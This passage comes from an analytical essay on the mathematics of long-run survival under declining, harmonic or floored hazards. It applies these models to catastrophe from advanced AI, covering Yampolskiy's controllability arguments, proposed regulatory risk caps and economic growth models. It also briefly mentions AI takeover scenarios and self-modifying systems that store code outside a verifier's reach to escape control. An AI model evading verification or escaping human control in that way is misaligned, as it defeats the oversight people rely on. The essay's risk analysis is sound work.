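The expected lifetime is even odder. The expected number of periods until the catastrophe equals 1, for the first period, plus the sum of the probabilities of surviving through period 1, through period 2 and so on. In the harmonic case those probabilities fall as N^(−c), which is itself a power law, so the same test applies a second time. If c is at most 1, the sum is infinite. With hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, half of all worlds are lost in the very first period and every world is lost eventually, but the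 average lifetime is infinite, because a few worlds last so long that they outweigh the rest. (The average is infinite whenever eventual survival has a positive probability, of course. The odd thing about the harmonic case is that it is infinite although nobody survives.)

When c is above 1, the expected lifetime is finite. Hazards of 2/3, 2/4, 2/5 and so on give an expected lifetime of two periods, while a constant hazard of 1% gives 100. A catastrophe that is certain to happen eventually can therefore be close or extremely far away. The harmonic case matters because not knowing the size of a constant risk can produce it.

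### Is there a slowest safe decline?

If the hazard never rises, a finite total requires it to fall faster than 1/n, in the sense that n × h_n must go to zero. A commenter in the 2008 thread about eternal survival proposed roughly this condition. It is necessary because the second half of the first n years contains at least n/2 yearly hazards, each at least h_n, so their sum is at least n × h_n/2. If the total over all years is finite, that sum must go to zero as n grows, and so must n × h_n.

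But falling faster than c/n is not sufficient. The hazard c/(n ln n), starting at n = 2, falls faster than c/n because ln n grows without limit. The corresponding area up to N, however, grows like c × ln(ln N), which also has no limit. This growth is so slow that at c = 1%, the chance of survival drops to one half only in a year whose number has more than 10^29 digits. If the hazard is instead c/(n (ln n)²), the area from 2 onwards is c/ln 2, which is finite. At c = 1%, these hazards add up to 2.1%, and the chance of surviving forever is about 98%.

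We can't tell from any finite number of years whether a hazard is falling fast enough to leave a chance of surviving for ever. A hazard of 1%/(n ln n) makes catastrophe certain, while 1%/n^1.1 leaves a 90% chance of surviving for ever. Yet from the fourth year onwards the first hazard is the *lower* of the two, and it stays lower for more than three million billion years. Hazards with exponents near 1 are also hard to tell apart. After a million years, a world with a hazard of 1%/n has an 86.6% chance of having survived, and a world with 1%/n^1.01 has an 87.4% chance. In the limit, the first chance falls to zero and the second to 37%.

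Dividing the hazard by further logarithms does not produce a final boundary either. The hazard c/(n × ln n × ln ln n), started late enough for every factor to be positive, also has an infinite total, but squaring the last factor makes the total finite. Hartman and Sprows (2002) recommend showing calculus students that no series lies on the boundary between the finite and infinite cases.

A short proof by the mathematician J. Marshall Ash covers the finite side. It starts with any sequence of hazards that has a finite total, and R_n is the part of that total still to come from year n onwards. The proof divides the hazard in year n by √R_n. As R_n shrinks towards zero, the new hazards exceed the old ones by a factor that grows without limit, but their total is still finite. The old hazard in year n is R_n − R_(n+1), so the new one is the area of a bar with that width and height 1/√R_n. This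 bar fits under the curve 1/√x between R_(n+1) and R_n. All the bars together fit under the curve between 0 and R_1, where the area is 2√R_1. If the division pushes an early hazard above 100%, the early years can keep their old hazards, since only the later ones affect whether the total is finite.

Applying this construction to Garwin's schedule gives a hazard that starts at 4.5% and falls by about 10.6% a year instead of 20%. The yearly hazards add up to 42%, just under the 45% limit that the proof guarantees. One can relax the new schedule in the same way, and each one after it, without ever reaching a slowest safe schedule.

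There is no slowest-growing infinite total, just as there is no slowest safe decline. If the hazards have an infinite sum, dividing each one by the running total up to that year makes them smaller by an ever-growing factor but leaves their sum infinite. To see why, start from any year and continue until the original running total has at least doubled. The hazards added in that time make up at least half of the new total, and none of them is divided by more than that total, so after the division they still add up to at least 1/2. The original total doubles infinitely many times, so the divided hazards also have an infinite sum. For example, the harmonic hazards 1/n have a running total of about ln n, so dividing by it gives roughly 1/(n ln n).

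A safety target of the form "the hazard must fall at least this fast" therefore cannot be both necessary and sufficient for a chance of eventual survival. Any exponent above 1 is sufficient, and so is any fixed percentage cut. Each is stricter than necessary, but a planner who could hold to an exponent of 1.1 forever would have little reason to care about the logarithmic cases between that and an exponent of 1.

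### When exposure grows

Every calculation so far concerns the hazard for the whole world. Engineers and regulators usually try to reduce the risk per exposure, where an exposure is a single event such as the release of one AI system.

In the earlier example, twenty developers create a total hazard of about 1% a year. If the number of releases grows by 30% a year while better methods cut the risk of each release by 20% a year, Garwin's rate of progress is no longer enough, because the yearly hazard is multiplied by 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 and so rises. The hazard falls only if the cut per release exceeds about 23% a year. With a cut of 25%, it falls by 2.5% a year, the hazards of all future years add up to about 40%, and the probability of eventual survival is about 67%.

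If exposure grows by a fixed percentage every year, no power-law decline in the risk per exposure can offset that growth indefinitely. Suppose the risk per exposure falls as 1/n², where n is the year, while exposure grows by only 2% a year, and the total hazard is 1% in the first year. The total hazard falls for about a century, to a low of around 1 in 140,000. It then rises, because exposure now grows by a larger percentage each year than the risk per exposure falls. After about 650 years, the hazard is back above 1%.

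When exposure itself grows as a power law, the exponents simply combine. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is the product of a technology level and an index of policies and tools that make the world safer. The index falls as (1 + t)^(−2), whatever happens to technology, and the technology level grows as (1 + t)^k. The hazard rate is therefore (1 + t)^(k−2), and it has a finite area only if k is below 1. If we scale it to start at 1% a year, the cumulative hazard is 1%/(1 − k):

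| Exponent of technological growth, k | Cumulative hazard | Eventual survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 37% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 |

At k = 1 the hazard rate is harmonic, so a permanent speed-up that raises k from just below 1 to just above it reduces the probability of eventual survival to zero, even though the safety index improves as quickly as before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner present this as a limitation of their argument that faster technological progress usually makes long-run survival more likely. Their argument assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up in balance, but in this example only the dangerous part does.

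The effect is reversed if safety depends on the level of technology rather than the date. Suppose the hazard rate is 1% divided by the technology level. If technology grows in proportion to time, the hazard falls as 1/t and catastrophe is certain. If technology grows as the square of time, the hazard falls as 1/t² and the world has a good chance of surviving. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the general point that a permanent acceleration can turn an infinite cumulative risk into a finite one. Whether faster progress helps or hurts therefore depends on whether safety advances with technology or on its own timetable, and the summability condition does not determine which is true.

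Counting releases instead of years doesn't avoid these complications, because it doesn't change whether the total hazard is finite. Let h_k be the chance that release k causes the catastrophe, given that no earlier release has. Adding these hazards one by one gives the same total as adding them in yearly batches. A year's actual hazard is slightly less than the sum of its releases' hazards, but this difference never turns a finite total into an infinite one or the reverse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do something similar when they calculate cumulative risk by technology level instead of by date. Each level counts in proportion to the time the world spends there, so the area under the curve is unchanged.

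The shape of the decline can change completely, though, when the hazard is measured per year instead of per release. Suppose the risk from release number k is 1%/k², and the number of releases doubles each year, starting from one. The yearly hazard is then 1%, 0.36%, 0.15%, 0.07%, and soon falls by about half every year. So a power-law decline across releases becomes a roughly geometric decline across years. The hazards add up to about 1.6% either way.

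If the risk of release number k is instead 1%/k, the decline is harmonic per release, and it takes about 7 × 10^29 releases to halve the chance of survival. But if the number of releases doubles every year, the yearly hazard is 1%, 0.83%, 0.76% and 0.73% in the first four years and levels off at about 0.69%. The 7 × 10^29 releases then take just under a hundred years. Releases of new systems could hardly double every year for a century, but the example shows that a harmonic decline offers little reassurance when nobody has specified what n counts.

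Spreading the releases over more years would not help in that example, because each release carries the same risk whenever it happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly note that bringing forward a fixed series of risky experiments leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged, while stopping before the dangerous ones reduces it. Delay does help if later releases are less risky, for instance because safety research continues between releases. If the risk of any release in year n is 1%/n², one release a year gives a total risk of 1.6%, while n releases in year n give a harmonic hazard, which makes catastrophe certain.

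## Why is a decline to a positive floor not enough?

A hazard has a floor if it never falls below some fixed level above zero. Even if it first drops by 99%, every later year adds at least the floor to the total hazard, so the total is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. The height of the floor affects only how long that takes.

### What a floor costs

Call the floor f. The chance of getting through any one period is at most 1 − f, so the chance of surviving N periods is at most (1 − f)^N, which tends to zero. Adding up these chances, as in the harmonic case, shows that the expected wait for the catastrophe is at most

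1 + (1 − f) + (1 − f)² + … = 1/f.

A harmonic decline can make catastrophe certain and still leave an infinite expected wait, which is impossible with a floor. If the hazard stays exactly at its floor, the chance of survival halves at regular intervals, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

| Floor | Half-life | Expected wait | Survival through 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a month | 5.7 years | 8.3 years | 1 in 170,000 |
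| 1 in 10,000 a year | 6,900 years | 10,000 years | 99% |
| 1 in a million a year | 690,000 years | 1 million years | 99.99% |

Most realistic hazards with a floor would start above it. Suppose the hazard in year n is f + g_n, where f is 1 in 10,000 and g_n follows Garwin's schedule, starting at 1% and falling by a fifth each year. The chance of surviving year n is then

1 − f − g_n = (1 − f) × (1 − g_n/(1 − f)).

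The chance of surviving N years is (1 − f)^N times a second product, which converges to about 95% because the g_n have a finite sum. The chance of survival is 94% after 100 years, 35% after 10,000 and 0.004% after 100,000. The declining part of the hazard adds about 5% to the cumulative hazard in total, while the floor adds that much every 500 years.

Whether the declining part of the risk or the floor deserves more attention depends on how far ahead one looks. The declining part contributes 5% to the cumulative hazard over the first century and the same 5% over 10,000 years, while the floor's contribution grows from 1% to 100%.

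The hazard can drop below f at times and still have an infinite total, as long as it returns to f infinitely often. For example, if crises occur in years 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, and there is no risk in between, the average yearly hazard tends to zero but the chance of surviving forever is still zero. The expected wait is no longer limited to 1/f, though, because the chance of survival does not fall below one half until the 69th crisis, about 3 × 10^20 years from the start.

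Stagnation can also leave the hazard rate at a positive floor. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, so it stays constant if technology stops advancing. They also imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If this happened enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

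### The perpetual safety machine

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has made perhaps the strongest case that the risk from advanced AI can never be zero. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he compares controlling superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans in every domain, to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He says developers may do a good job with the next few models, but the systems keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and encounter malevolent people. Humanity has no second chance, unlike someone who can get a new password after their account is hacked. Yampolskiy concludes that safety would require the most complex software ever written to be free of bugs on the first try and to remain so for a hundred years or more.

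Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments from the same podcast into their premises. They found one premise that Yampolskiy leaves unstated, that nobody has ever built a complex software system and kept it free of bugs indefinitely. From this they conclude that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. That conclusion is true whenever the hazard is above zero in any period, but it doesn't determine the probability of survival. For example, a hazard that halves every year rules out a guarantee but can still leave a good chance of surviving forever.

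The analogy with perpetual motion has the same gap. A wheel stops because friction takes some of its energy on every turn. If the loss were 1% on the first turn and halved on each later one, the wheel would keep about 98% of its energy forever. Friction in a real axle doesn't shrink like that, but Yampolskiy would need to give a comparable reason why the risk from AI cannot keep shrinking.

He nearly concedes that it can. He says formal verification, in which developers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, might reach 99.9%, and that exponentially more resources would bring it closer to 100% but never all the way. Suppose each extra nine takes ten times the resources. The chance of failure is then inversely proportional to the resources. If they grow by 3% a year and everything else stays the same, the hazard falls by about 3% a year and has a finite total. If they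 instead grow by the same amount every year, the hazard in year n falls roughly as 1/n, and catastrophe is certain.

Yampolskiy also argues that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, or about 3 × 10^18 decisions, will eventually run into a problem. For a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them, the risk per decision would have to average about 1 in 3 × 10^19. This standard is extraordinary, but it applies to catastrophic decisions, not to every bug. Fridman objects that getting a model to do something unintended is far from destroying civilisation. Yampolskiy replies that the damage from a failure grows with the system's capabilities.

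That reply belongs to another of his arguments, which gives a stronger reason to doubt long-run survival. He accepts that defenders can keep up "for a while", but expects the gap in intelligence to become too big, since defenders have to protect everything and an attacker needs only one weakness. He thinks ten times the computing power makes a model better, while ten times the money does not give a safety organisation ten times the results. If he is right, the hazard will rise, and catastrophe is certain. But this is a prediction about the relative speed of two kinds of progress, and it does not follow from the impossibility of perfect safety. His evidence in the interview is mostly impressionistic, such as that he can name ten breakthrough papers in machine learning but would struggle to name equally important ones in safety.

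Koçak and colleagues contrast this with the position of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who expects gradual development in which every new threat meets a countermeasure, a contest he describes as a cat-and-mouse game. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that human extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. If each round of LeCun's game carried the same small risk of an irreversible loss, the risk would have a positive floor there too, so his optimism depends on the failures being recoverable or on the rounds becoming safer.

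Yampolskiy's written case is more uncompromising. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that people can at best hope for safer AI, never 100% safe AI, and that where existential risks are concerned "there is no such thing as partial safety". Humanity either survives or does not, so the claim is true of outcomes, but safety can still be partial because the probability of survival comes in degrees.

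The paper uses Yudkowsky's distinction between two meanings of "impossible", which are that someone has proved a thing impossible from stated axioms, or that the speaker sees no way to do it. Yampolskiy aims for proof and deliberately studies the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. But proving that no method of control works perfectly in that case would not put a lower limit on the yearly risk from the systems people actually build, though that risk could still be high.

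A demand for perfect safety would also rule out Yampolskiy's own remedy, which is not to build superintelligence. He would pause development until developers have specific tools for explaining, predicting and controlling their systems, and would make the pause permanent if they never get them. But he warns that regulation will not help once anyone can train such a model on a desktop computer. A ban therefore has a hazard too, and the choice between a ban and continued development depends on how large each hazard would be and whether it would fall.

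### Where a floor could come from

To show that the hazard has a floor, it is not enough to show that it is above zero in every period. It must stay above some particular positive level, or keep returning to it.

A simple model in *Survivorship curves and existential risk* separates errors from catastrophes. Disasters happen at a rate λ, each has a probability p of killing everyone, and the hazard rate is λ × p. Perhaps AI systems will always produce at least one serious failure a year, so that λ has a floor. At one failure a year, if the chance that a failure becomes a catastrophe starts at 1% and falls by 5% a year, the world still has about an 82% chance of surviving for ever. The hazard rate has a floor only if p also stops falling.

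Errors in specifying or checking goals could create a floor. Yampolskiy argues that people do not agree on what they want from AI, that nobody can prove anything about the inner states of humans, and that any program used to verify an AI system must itself be verified. But a lasting floor requires new flaws to keep appearing, because a single flaw that persists from year to year need not produce a constant hazard. In the earlier example, the hidden flaw either caused a catastrophe in the first year or did not exist.

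Self-modifying systems might keep the risk above a positive floor. *Designing for perpetual control* describes a machine that constantly learns and so constantly changes its own state, and raises the possibility that only a tiny fraction of the possible changes are safe. Each change would then be another chance for the system to become unsafe. Yampolskiy adds that such a system could store parts of its code outside itself, where a verifier would miss them. If people could check each change, or slow the changes down as the system matured, the risk might still decline.

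Deliberate misuse is harder to eliminate through experience, because attackers adapt to the defences. Yampolskiy expects some psychopaths and doomsday cults to use whatever capabilities they can get. Random hardware faults also keep occurring after engineers understand earlier ones. Extra safeguards can make each fault less dangerous, unless a common-mode failure disables all of them at once.

New developers could create a floor even if every experienced company became perfectly safe. Suppose two newcomers enter each year without their predecessors' lessons, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with its first system. The yearly hazard then never falls below about 0.2%, a half-life of roughly 350 years. To remove this floor, the lessons would have to reach newcomers before they release anything, for instance through standard tools or licensing, or the number of newcomers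 would have to fall.

All of these mechanisms are plausible, but none gives a number below which the hazard cannot fall. Modellers often assume a floor anyway. A reply in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* criticises a model in which a dangerous period gives way to a constant extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving another million years is about 10^−43. The writer says this basically assumes that a long-lived, technologically advanced civilisation is impossible. An implausible result can still be correct, but anyone who chooses a floor for mathematical convenience should know how strong an assumption they are making.

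A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* makes a similar complaint about a floor of 1 in 10,000 per century. The essay calls a fall to that level a huge reduction, of 200,000% (a factor of about 2,000). The commenter replies that engineers routinely reduce the chance of failure by more than that in aircraft, rockets and computers. This is a good reason to doubt that the floor must be as high as 1 in 10,000. But reducing the risk by any fixed factor, however large, only leads to a lower constant hazard unless the improvement continues.

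Uncertainty about whether a floor exists makes a large difference to the forecast. Someone who is 90% sure there is a floor, and thinks humanity would have an 80% chance of lasting forever without one, should put the overall chance of lasting forever at 8% (10% of 80%), rather than the zero that certainty about the floor would imply.

### A cap of 1% a month

Governments could also create a floor by law, if they capped the risk at a fixed level and companies always used the full allowance. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that each leading company might have to keep its existential risk below, for example, 1% a month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a coming period, and the limit would apply to a weighted average of their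 estimates.

The figure of 1% a month comes from an illustrative scenario. AI Futures Project supposes that, at full speed, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually every cognitive task takes a year and a half and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might reduce that chance to around 40% without letting China take the lead. Dividing this risk among three companies gives each roughly 1% a month. Three companies always at that limit would reach a combined risk of 40% after about seventeen months, so the figures agree over a short period.

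AI Futures Project itself calls the threshold of 1% a month "enormously high" in one sense. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a 1 in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour. AI Futures Project defends the threshold on the grounds that even this limit might be extremely hard to meet while AI is advancing so quickly, and that the alternative in the scenario is worse.

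If the cap lasted, the result would be much worse than 40%. With three companies always at the limit, the chance of survival would halve every 23 months, falling to 2.7% after ten years and 0.07% after twenty. The chance would be higher if companies stayed well below the cap, so a monthly ceiling bounds the total probability of catastrophe "only loosely" (Gan, 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). But safety takes money and time, and a company in a race has a reason to take as much risk as the law allows.

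A fixed cap of 1% is therefore defensible only as a temporary measure, which is how AI Futures Project presents it. Its plan is for the United States to slow down "for a temporary period", probably a year or so at most, before Chinese companies catch up. It says domestic regulation would be useful only for a limited time, and it would adjust the threshold as evidence comes in. It also hopes for an international agreement that could provide years or even decades more, and over that time a cap would have to keep falling. If each company's allowance started at 1% and shrank by 5% every month, three companies could use their full allowances forever and still leave about a 55% chance of survival.

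A much stricter cap would have the same long-run problem. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* suggests that developers of general AI might have to show that a model's risk of escaping human control is below, say, 0.002% a year, which it gives as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors. One model at that limit would have a half-life of about 35,000 years, but a hundred would together have a half-life of about 350 years. A cap per model or per company limits the world's total hazard only if the number of models or companies is also limited.

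### Other endings

So far, calling an AI catastrophe "certain" has assumed that humanity doesn't first go extinct from another cause, such as an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption. In their work on growth and risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that if humanity avoided every human-made catastrophe, it would succumb to a natural one instead.

Suppose that AI has a constant hazard rate f and all other causes together have a constant rate m. In any short interval, the chances of the two kinds of ending are in the ratio f to m. Whenever the end comes, the probability that AI caused it is therefore

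f/(f + m).

This is below 1 whenever m is above zero. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the same formula for a race between extinction and the emergence of humans able to make scientific observations.

Their main result is an upper limit on natural extinction risk, based on how long humans have already survived. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, and a constant extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 a year would have given them only a 10% chance of getting this far. A rate of 1 in 14,000 would have made it about a one-in-a-million event. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the 10% limit falls to 1 in 870,000. Each limit on m gives a lower limit on AI's share of the endings:

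| Constant hazard from AI | If natural risk is 1 in 870,000 a year | If it is 1 in 87,000 | If it is 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 99.9% | 98.9% | 93% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98.9% | 90% | 58% |
| 1 in a million | 47% | 8% | 1.4% |

If the annual risk from AI levels off at 1 in 10,000, AI would cause the eventual catastrophe in about 99% of cases, using the lowest estimate of natural risk. If it levels off at 1 in a million, a natural catastrophe could easily happen first.

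The estimate of natural risk might be too low because only survivors can make it. If humans needed a long time to develop science, those who did would see a long record of survival even if extinction had been likely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test several models of this bias. When science can arise early by chance, their limits on the risk change by less than a factor of two. When science always takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years, we can learn almost nothing from the record, but they consider this model implausible. Extinction rates among other mammals and the frequency of known disasters are also consistent with their limits.

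The natural rate is only part of m, because other human-made dangers can also cause extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of nuclear war in 1962. If the chance of war that year was one in three, the low end of Kennedy's estimate, and 1 in 1,000 such wars would cause extinction, the extinction risk was 1 in 3,000. If every year were that dangerous, an annual AI floor of 1 in 10,000 would account for only 23% of the total risk.

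Other causes of extinction also make the exact speed of a decline less important. A harmonic hazard of 1%/n in year n makes an AI catastrophe certain if nothing else can end humanity. With a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance that AI comes first is only about 13%, because most of the harmonic hazard falls after humanity would probably have died out anyway. If the AI hazard instead stays at a floor of 1 in 10,000 a year, it starts a hundred times lower, but the chance that AI comes first is about 99%.

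## Can growing wealth and safety knowledge make the hazard fall fast enough?

For the hazard to keep falling forever, something must keep lowering it. Growing wealth might do this, because richer societies can afford to give up more for safety. Growing knowledge might too, because what people learn about controlling one AI system may protect them from every later one. Economists have modelled what each would have to achieve for the hazard to fall fast enough.

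### The time of perils

Many people who worry about human extinction believe the danger is high now but will later fall close to zero. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous period the "time of perils". He imagined that civilisations on many planets invent technologies powerful enough to destroy themselves, and that some learn to limit the use of these technologies while others perish. The philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have taken similar views, and Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

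The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* models this belief as a constant risk for some number of centuries, followed by a permanent drop to a much lower constant risk. The perilous period has to be short for humanity to have a good chance of surviving it. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity has a 64% chance of getting through two centuries but only an 11% chance of getting through ten. If the risk then drops to 0.1% a century, the chance of survival halves about every 69,000 years. That allows for a very long future, but because the risk never falls any further, Thorstad's version of the hypothesis gives humanity no chance of surviving indefinitely.

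Thorstad objects that people who believe in the time of perils give little reason to expect even that single drop. They think the risk is high because new technology is so destructive, but future technology will presumably be more powerful, which suggests that the risk will rise. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail, and he tests it on one kind of wisdom, unity between nations. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to count everybody's losses instead of only its own, its stake in preventing extinction would grow twentyfold, but he thinks the risk would have to fall by far more than a factor of twenty.

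He discusses AI only in a footnote, where he sets aside the argument that advanced AI could itself end the time of perils. In a comment on *Summary*, Harris's (2023) overview of the paper, one reader objected that AI is the main reason most people believe in the hypothesis at all. Another commenter, Wei Dai, argued that a civilisation close to the limits of possible technology could build defences against every known danger and would no longer have to fear surprises, but still allowed perhaps a 20% chance that some threat has no affordable defence. A third reader expected the risk of AI escaping human control to recur every century, for as long as humans are much less intelligent than the systems they control.

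Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with Thorstad that people have mostly asserted the hypothesis without a strong defence. They try to supply one with their economic model.

### Safety as a luxury

In the version of December 2024, the level of technology A grows at a constant rate g and sets the most that people could consume. A planner decides what share x of this they actually consume. The rest goes on safety, for instance through bans on risky processes or spending on the detection of new diseases. The hazard rate is

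δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, α is above zero, and β is greater than both α and 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. If people consume everything they can, doubling the level of technology then doubles the hazard. But halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter. If technology doubles and people go on consuming what they did before, x halves, and the hazard ends up at half its old level.

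How much the planner gives up depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When consumption doubles, one more unit is worth 71% as much as before if γ is 0.5, 50% if γ is 1, and 35% if γ is 1.5.

While people are poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and the future they could lose becomes more valuable, so the planner starts to give up some consumption for safety. If γ is above 1, the hazard then falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists have proposed for pollution.

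Once the planner has started to pay, a simple balance determines the hazard. Raising consumption by 1% brings a gain in proportion to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption. It also raises the hazard by β%, which costs β × δ × v, where v is the value of civilisation's future. At the best policy the two are equal, so

δ = C^(1−γ)/(β × v).

Consumption grows exponentially in the long run. If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, so v approaches a constant while C^(1−γ) shrinks exponentially. If γ is exactly 1, the top of the fraction is constant and v grows in proportion to time. If γ is below 1, the top and bottom grow at the same rate, and the hazard settles at a positive level. One parameter therefore produces three of the main cases of the summability theorem:

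| γ | Hazard in the long run | With the simulation's other values | Eventual survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | exponential decline | falls 0.4% a year at γ = 1.5 | about 65% |
| 1 | proportional to 1/t | approaches 1/t | 0 |
| Below 1 | positive floor | 0.5% a year at γ = 0.5 | 0 |

The simulation uses γ = 1.5, and technology grows by 2% a year. It starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers became possible. The hazard reaches about 0.1% a year in 2024, peaks at a little under 0.2% around 2050, and then declines. The 65% is the chance of survival from 2024 onwards.

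The hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 173 years to halve, and more than nine-tenths of the cumulative hazard comes after the peak. A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. The decline also requires people to give up a very large share of their potential consumption. Technology grows by 2% a year, but consumption eventually grows by only 0.8%, because the share of potential output that people consume halves about every 58 years. People several centuries from now would devote almost everything they could produce to safety and still be richer than their ancestors.

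The planner does not have to care much about the distant future for this to happen, because growing wealth alone makes safety worth buying. In the simulation, the planner discounts the future at 2% a year, so welfare a century away counts for only about 14% as much as welfare now.

The result depends heavily on γ. At γ = 1.1 the hazard falls only about 0.1% a year in the long run, and at γ = 1 catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. The choice is reasonable, but the estimate describes how people value consumption at the incomes economists have observed, and the survival result requires it to hold at incomes thousands of times higher.

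When γ is below 1, growth can even make catastrophe come sooner. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the other values stay the same. Catastrophe is then certain eventually, with or without growth. If technology had stopped at its 1949 level, the hazard would be about 0.024% a year and the expected wait about 4,200 years. With continued growth, the hazard approaches 0.5% a year and the expected wait is about 200 years.

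### What if growth slows down?

In the simulation, the hazard's rate of decline is one-fifth of the growth rate of technology. In the long run the hazard is therefore proportional to A^(−1/5). If technology grows only as a power of time, t^k, the hazard falls as t^(−k/5), and its total is finite only if k is above 5. The general condition is

k > (β + γ − 1)/((β − α)(γ − 1)).

The December 2024 version has α − β in the denominator. This must be a mistake, because β is greater than α, so the threshold would be negative and any growth would be enough.

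Technology that grows as t^5 grows by about 5% in year 100 and 0.5% in year 1,000. Growth slower than t^5 leaves no chance of eventual survival, even with an ideal planner. Linear growth is never enough with these values of α and β, because the threshold for k is 1 + 2/(γ − 1), which stays above 1 however large γ is. Slow growth makes catastrophe certain here because safety comes from wealth, whereas in the earlier example the safety index improved on its own timetable and faster growth could make catastrophe certain.

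Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since changed how they describe the effect of growth. In 2024 they argued that faster technological development typically lowers the chance of catastrophe, unless policy fails badly or speed is itself dangerous. In the December 2025 version, they instead describe a risk-minimising growth rate that is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk up to that rate, but beyond it the world has to choose between the two.

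2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, quotes an explanation of why the safest growth rate can be finite. If doubling the number of risky experiments run at once more than doubles the hazard, faster growth raises the total risk from those experiments. The safest rate is still above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

2PM reads the paper as an argument against any slowdown, because freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". That claim is true of a permanent freeze that leaves the hazard constant. A pause of a year or two adds only a finite amount to the cumulative hazard, and can reduce the total if people use the time to learn how to make later systems safer.

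### Free riders and races

The planner in this model counts everybody's losses and knows how dangerous each technology is. No such planner exists. Thorstad raised this objection, among others, to an earlier draft that Aschenbrenner wrote alone.

He also objected that the draft made consumption the source of the risk, when the main worries are about technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. The newer model largely fixes this, because a higher level of technology raises the hazard directly. His objection that safety technology can create dangers of its own is harder to answer. A system that can push asteroids away from the Earth, for example, could also push them towards it.

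In the newer model, this doubt is about whether β is greater than α. If it is not, people cannot keep lowering the hazard unless their consumption falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set that case aside because faster or slower growth would then make no difference to survival. That is a good reason to study the case where β is greater than α, but it isn't evidence that β is greater in the real world.

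As for the missing planner, Thorstad points out that safety is a global public good. Each country pays the full cost of its own precautions but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose twenty equal countries each choose their own x by balancing gain against harm, but count only the losses to their own people. Each then ignores nineteen-twentieths of the harm it risks. With the simulation's values, the long-run hazard is about 11 times (20^0.8) as high as under a single planner. The countries also start spending on safety much later, after the hazard has climbed to roughly 1.5% a year. The chance of survival falls from 65% to between 1% and 4%.

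Even so, the hazard eventually falls by the same 0.4% a year, so its total over time is finite. A fixed number of free riders therefore makes survival much less likely but still possible. Survival can become impossible if their number keeps growing. If the number of independent actors rose by 0.5% a year, for instance because dangerous technology kept getting cheaper, the hazard would stop falling.

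A race for power can do the same with a fixed number of actors. One commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, argued that the fear of conquest can drive countries to develop dangerous technology no matter how much they consume. The formula for the hazard would then include the advantage over rivals as a gain from taking risks, and this gain would not shrink as everyone got richer. Because the value of the future has an upper limit when γ is above 1, the hazard could not fall below a fixed level. The case for a lasting decline therefore depends on risk-taking losing its appeal as people get richer, which is plausible when the gain is a new consumer product but much less so when it is a military advantage.

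Restraint by one side can even backfire. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country whose rival keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on the leader's risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one, because it slows the leader at the most dangerous stage and gives the rival time to catch up.

The planner may also act too late. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) accepts that rising danger would lead people to invest in safety unless something, such as a lack of coordination, stops them. But the goals of a transformative AI system might become fixed before anyone realises that growth is adding to the risk. People could then underestimate the danger and never take the measures that would reduce the hazard.

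Finally, some part of the risk may not respond to spending at all. If that part is constant, it is a floor.

### How fast must safety knowledge grow?

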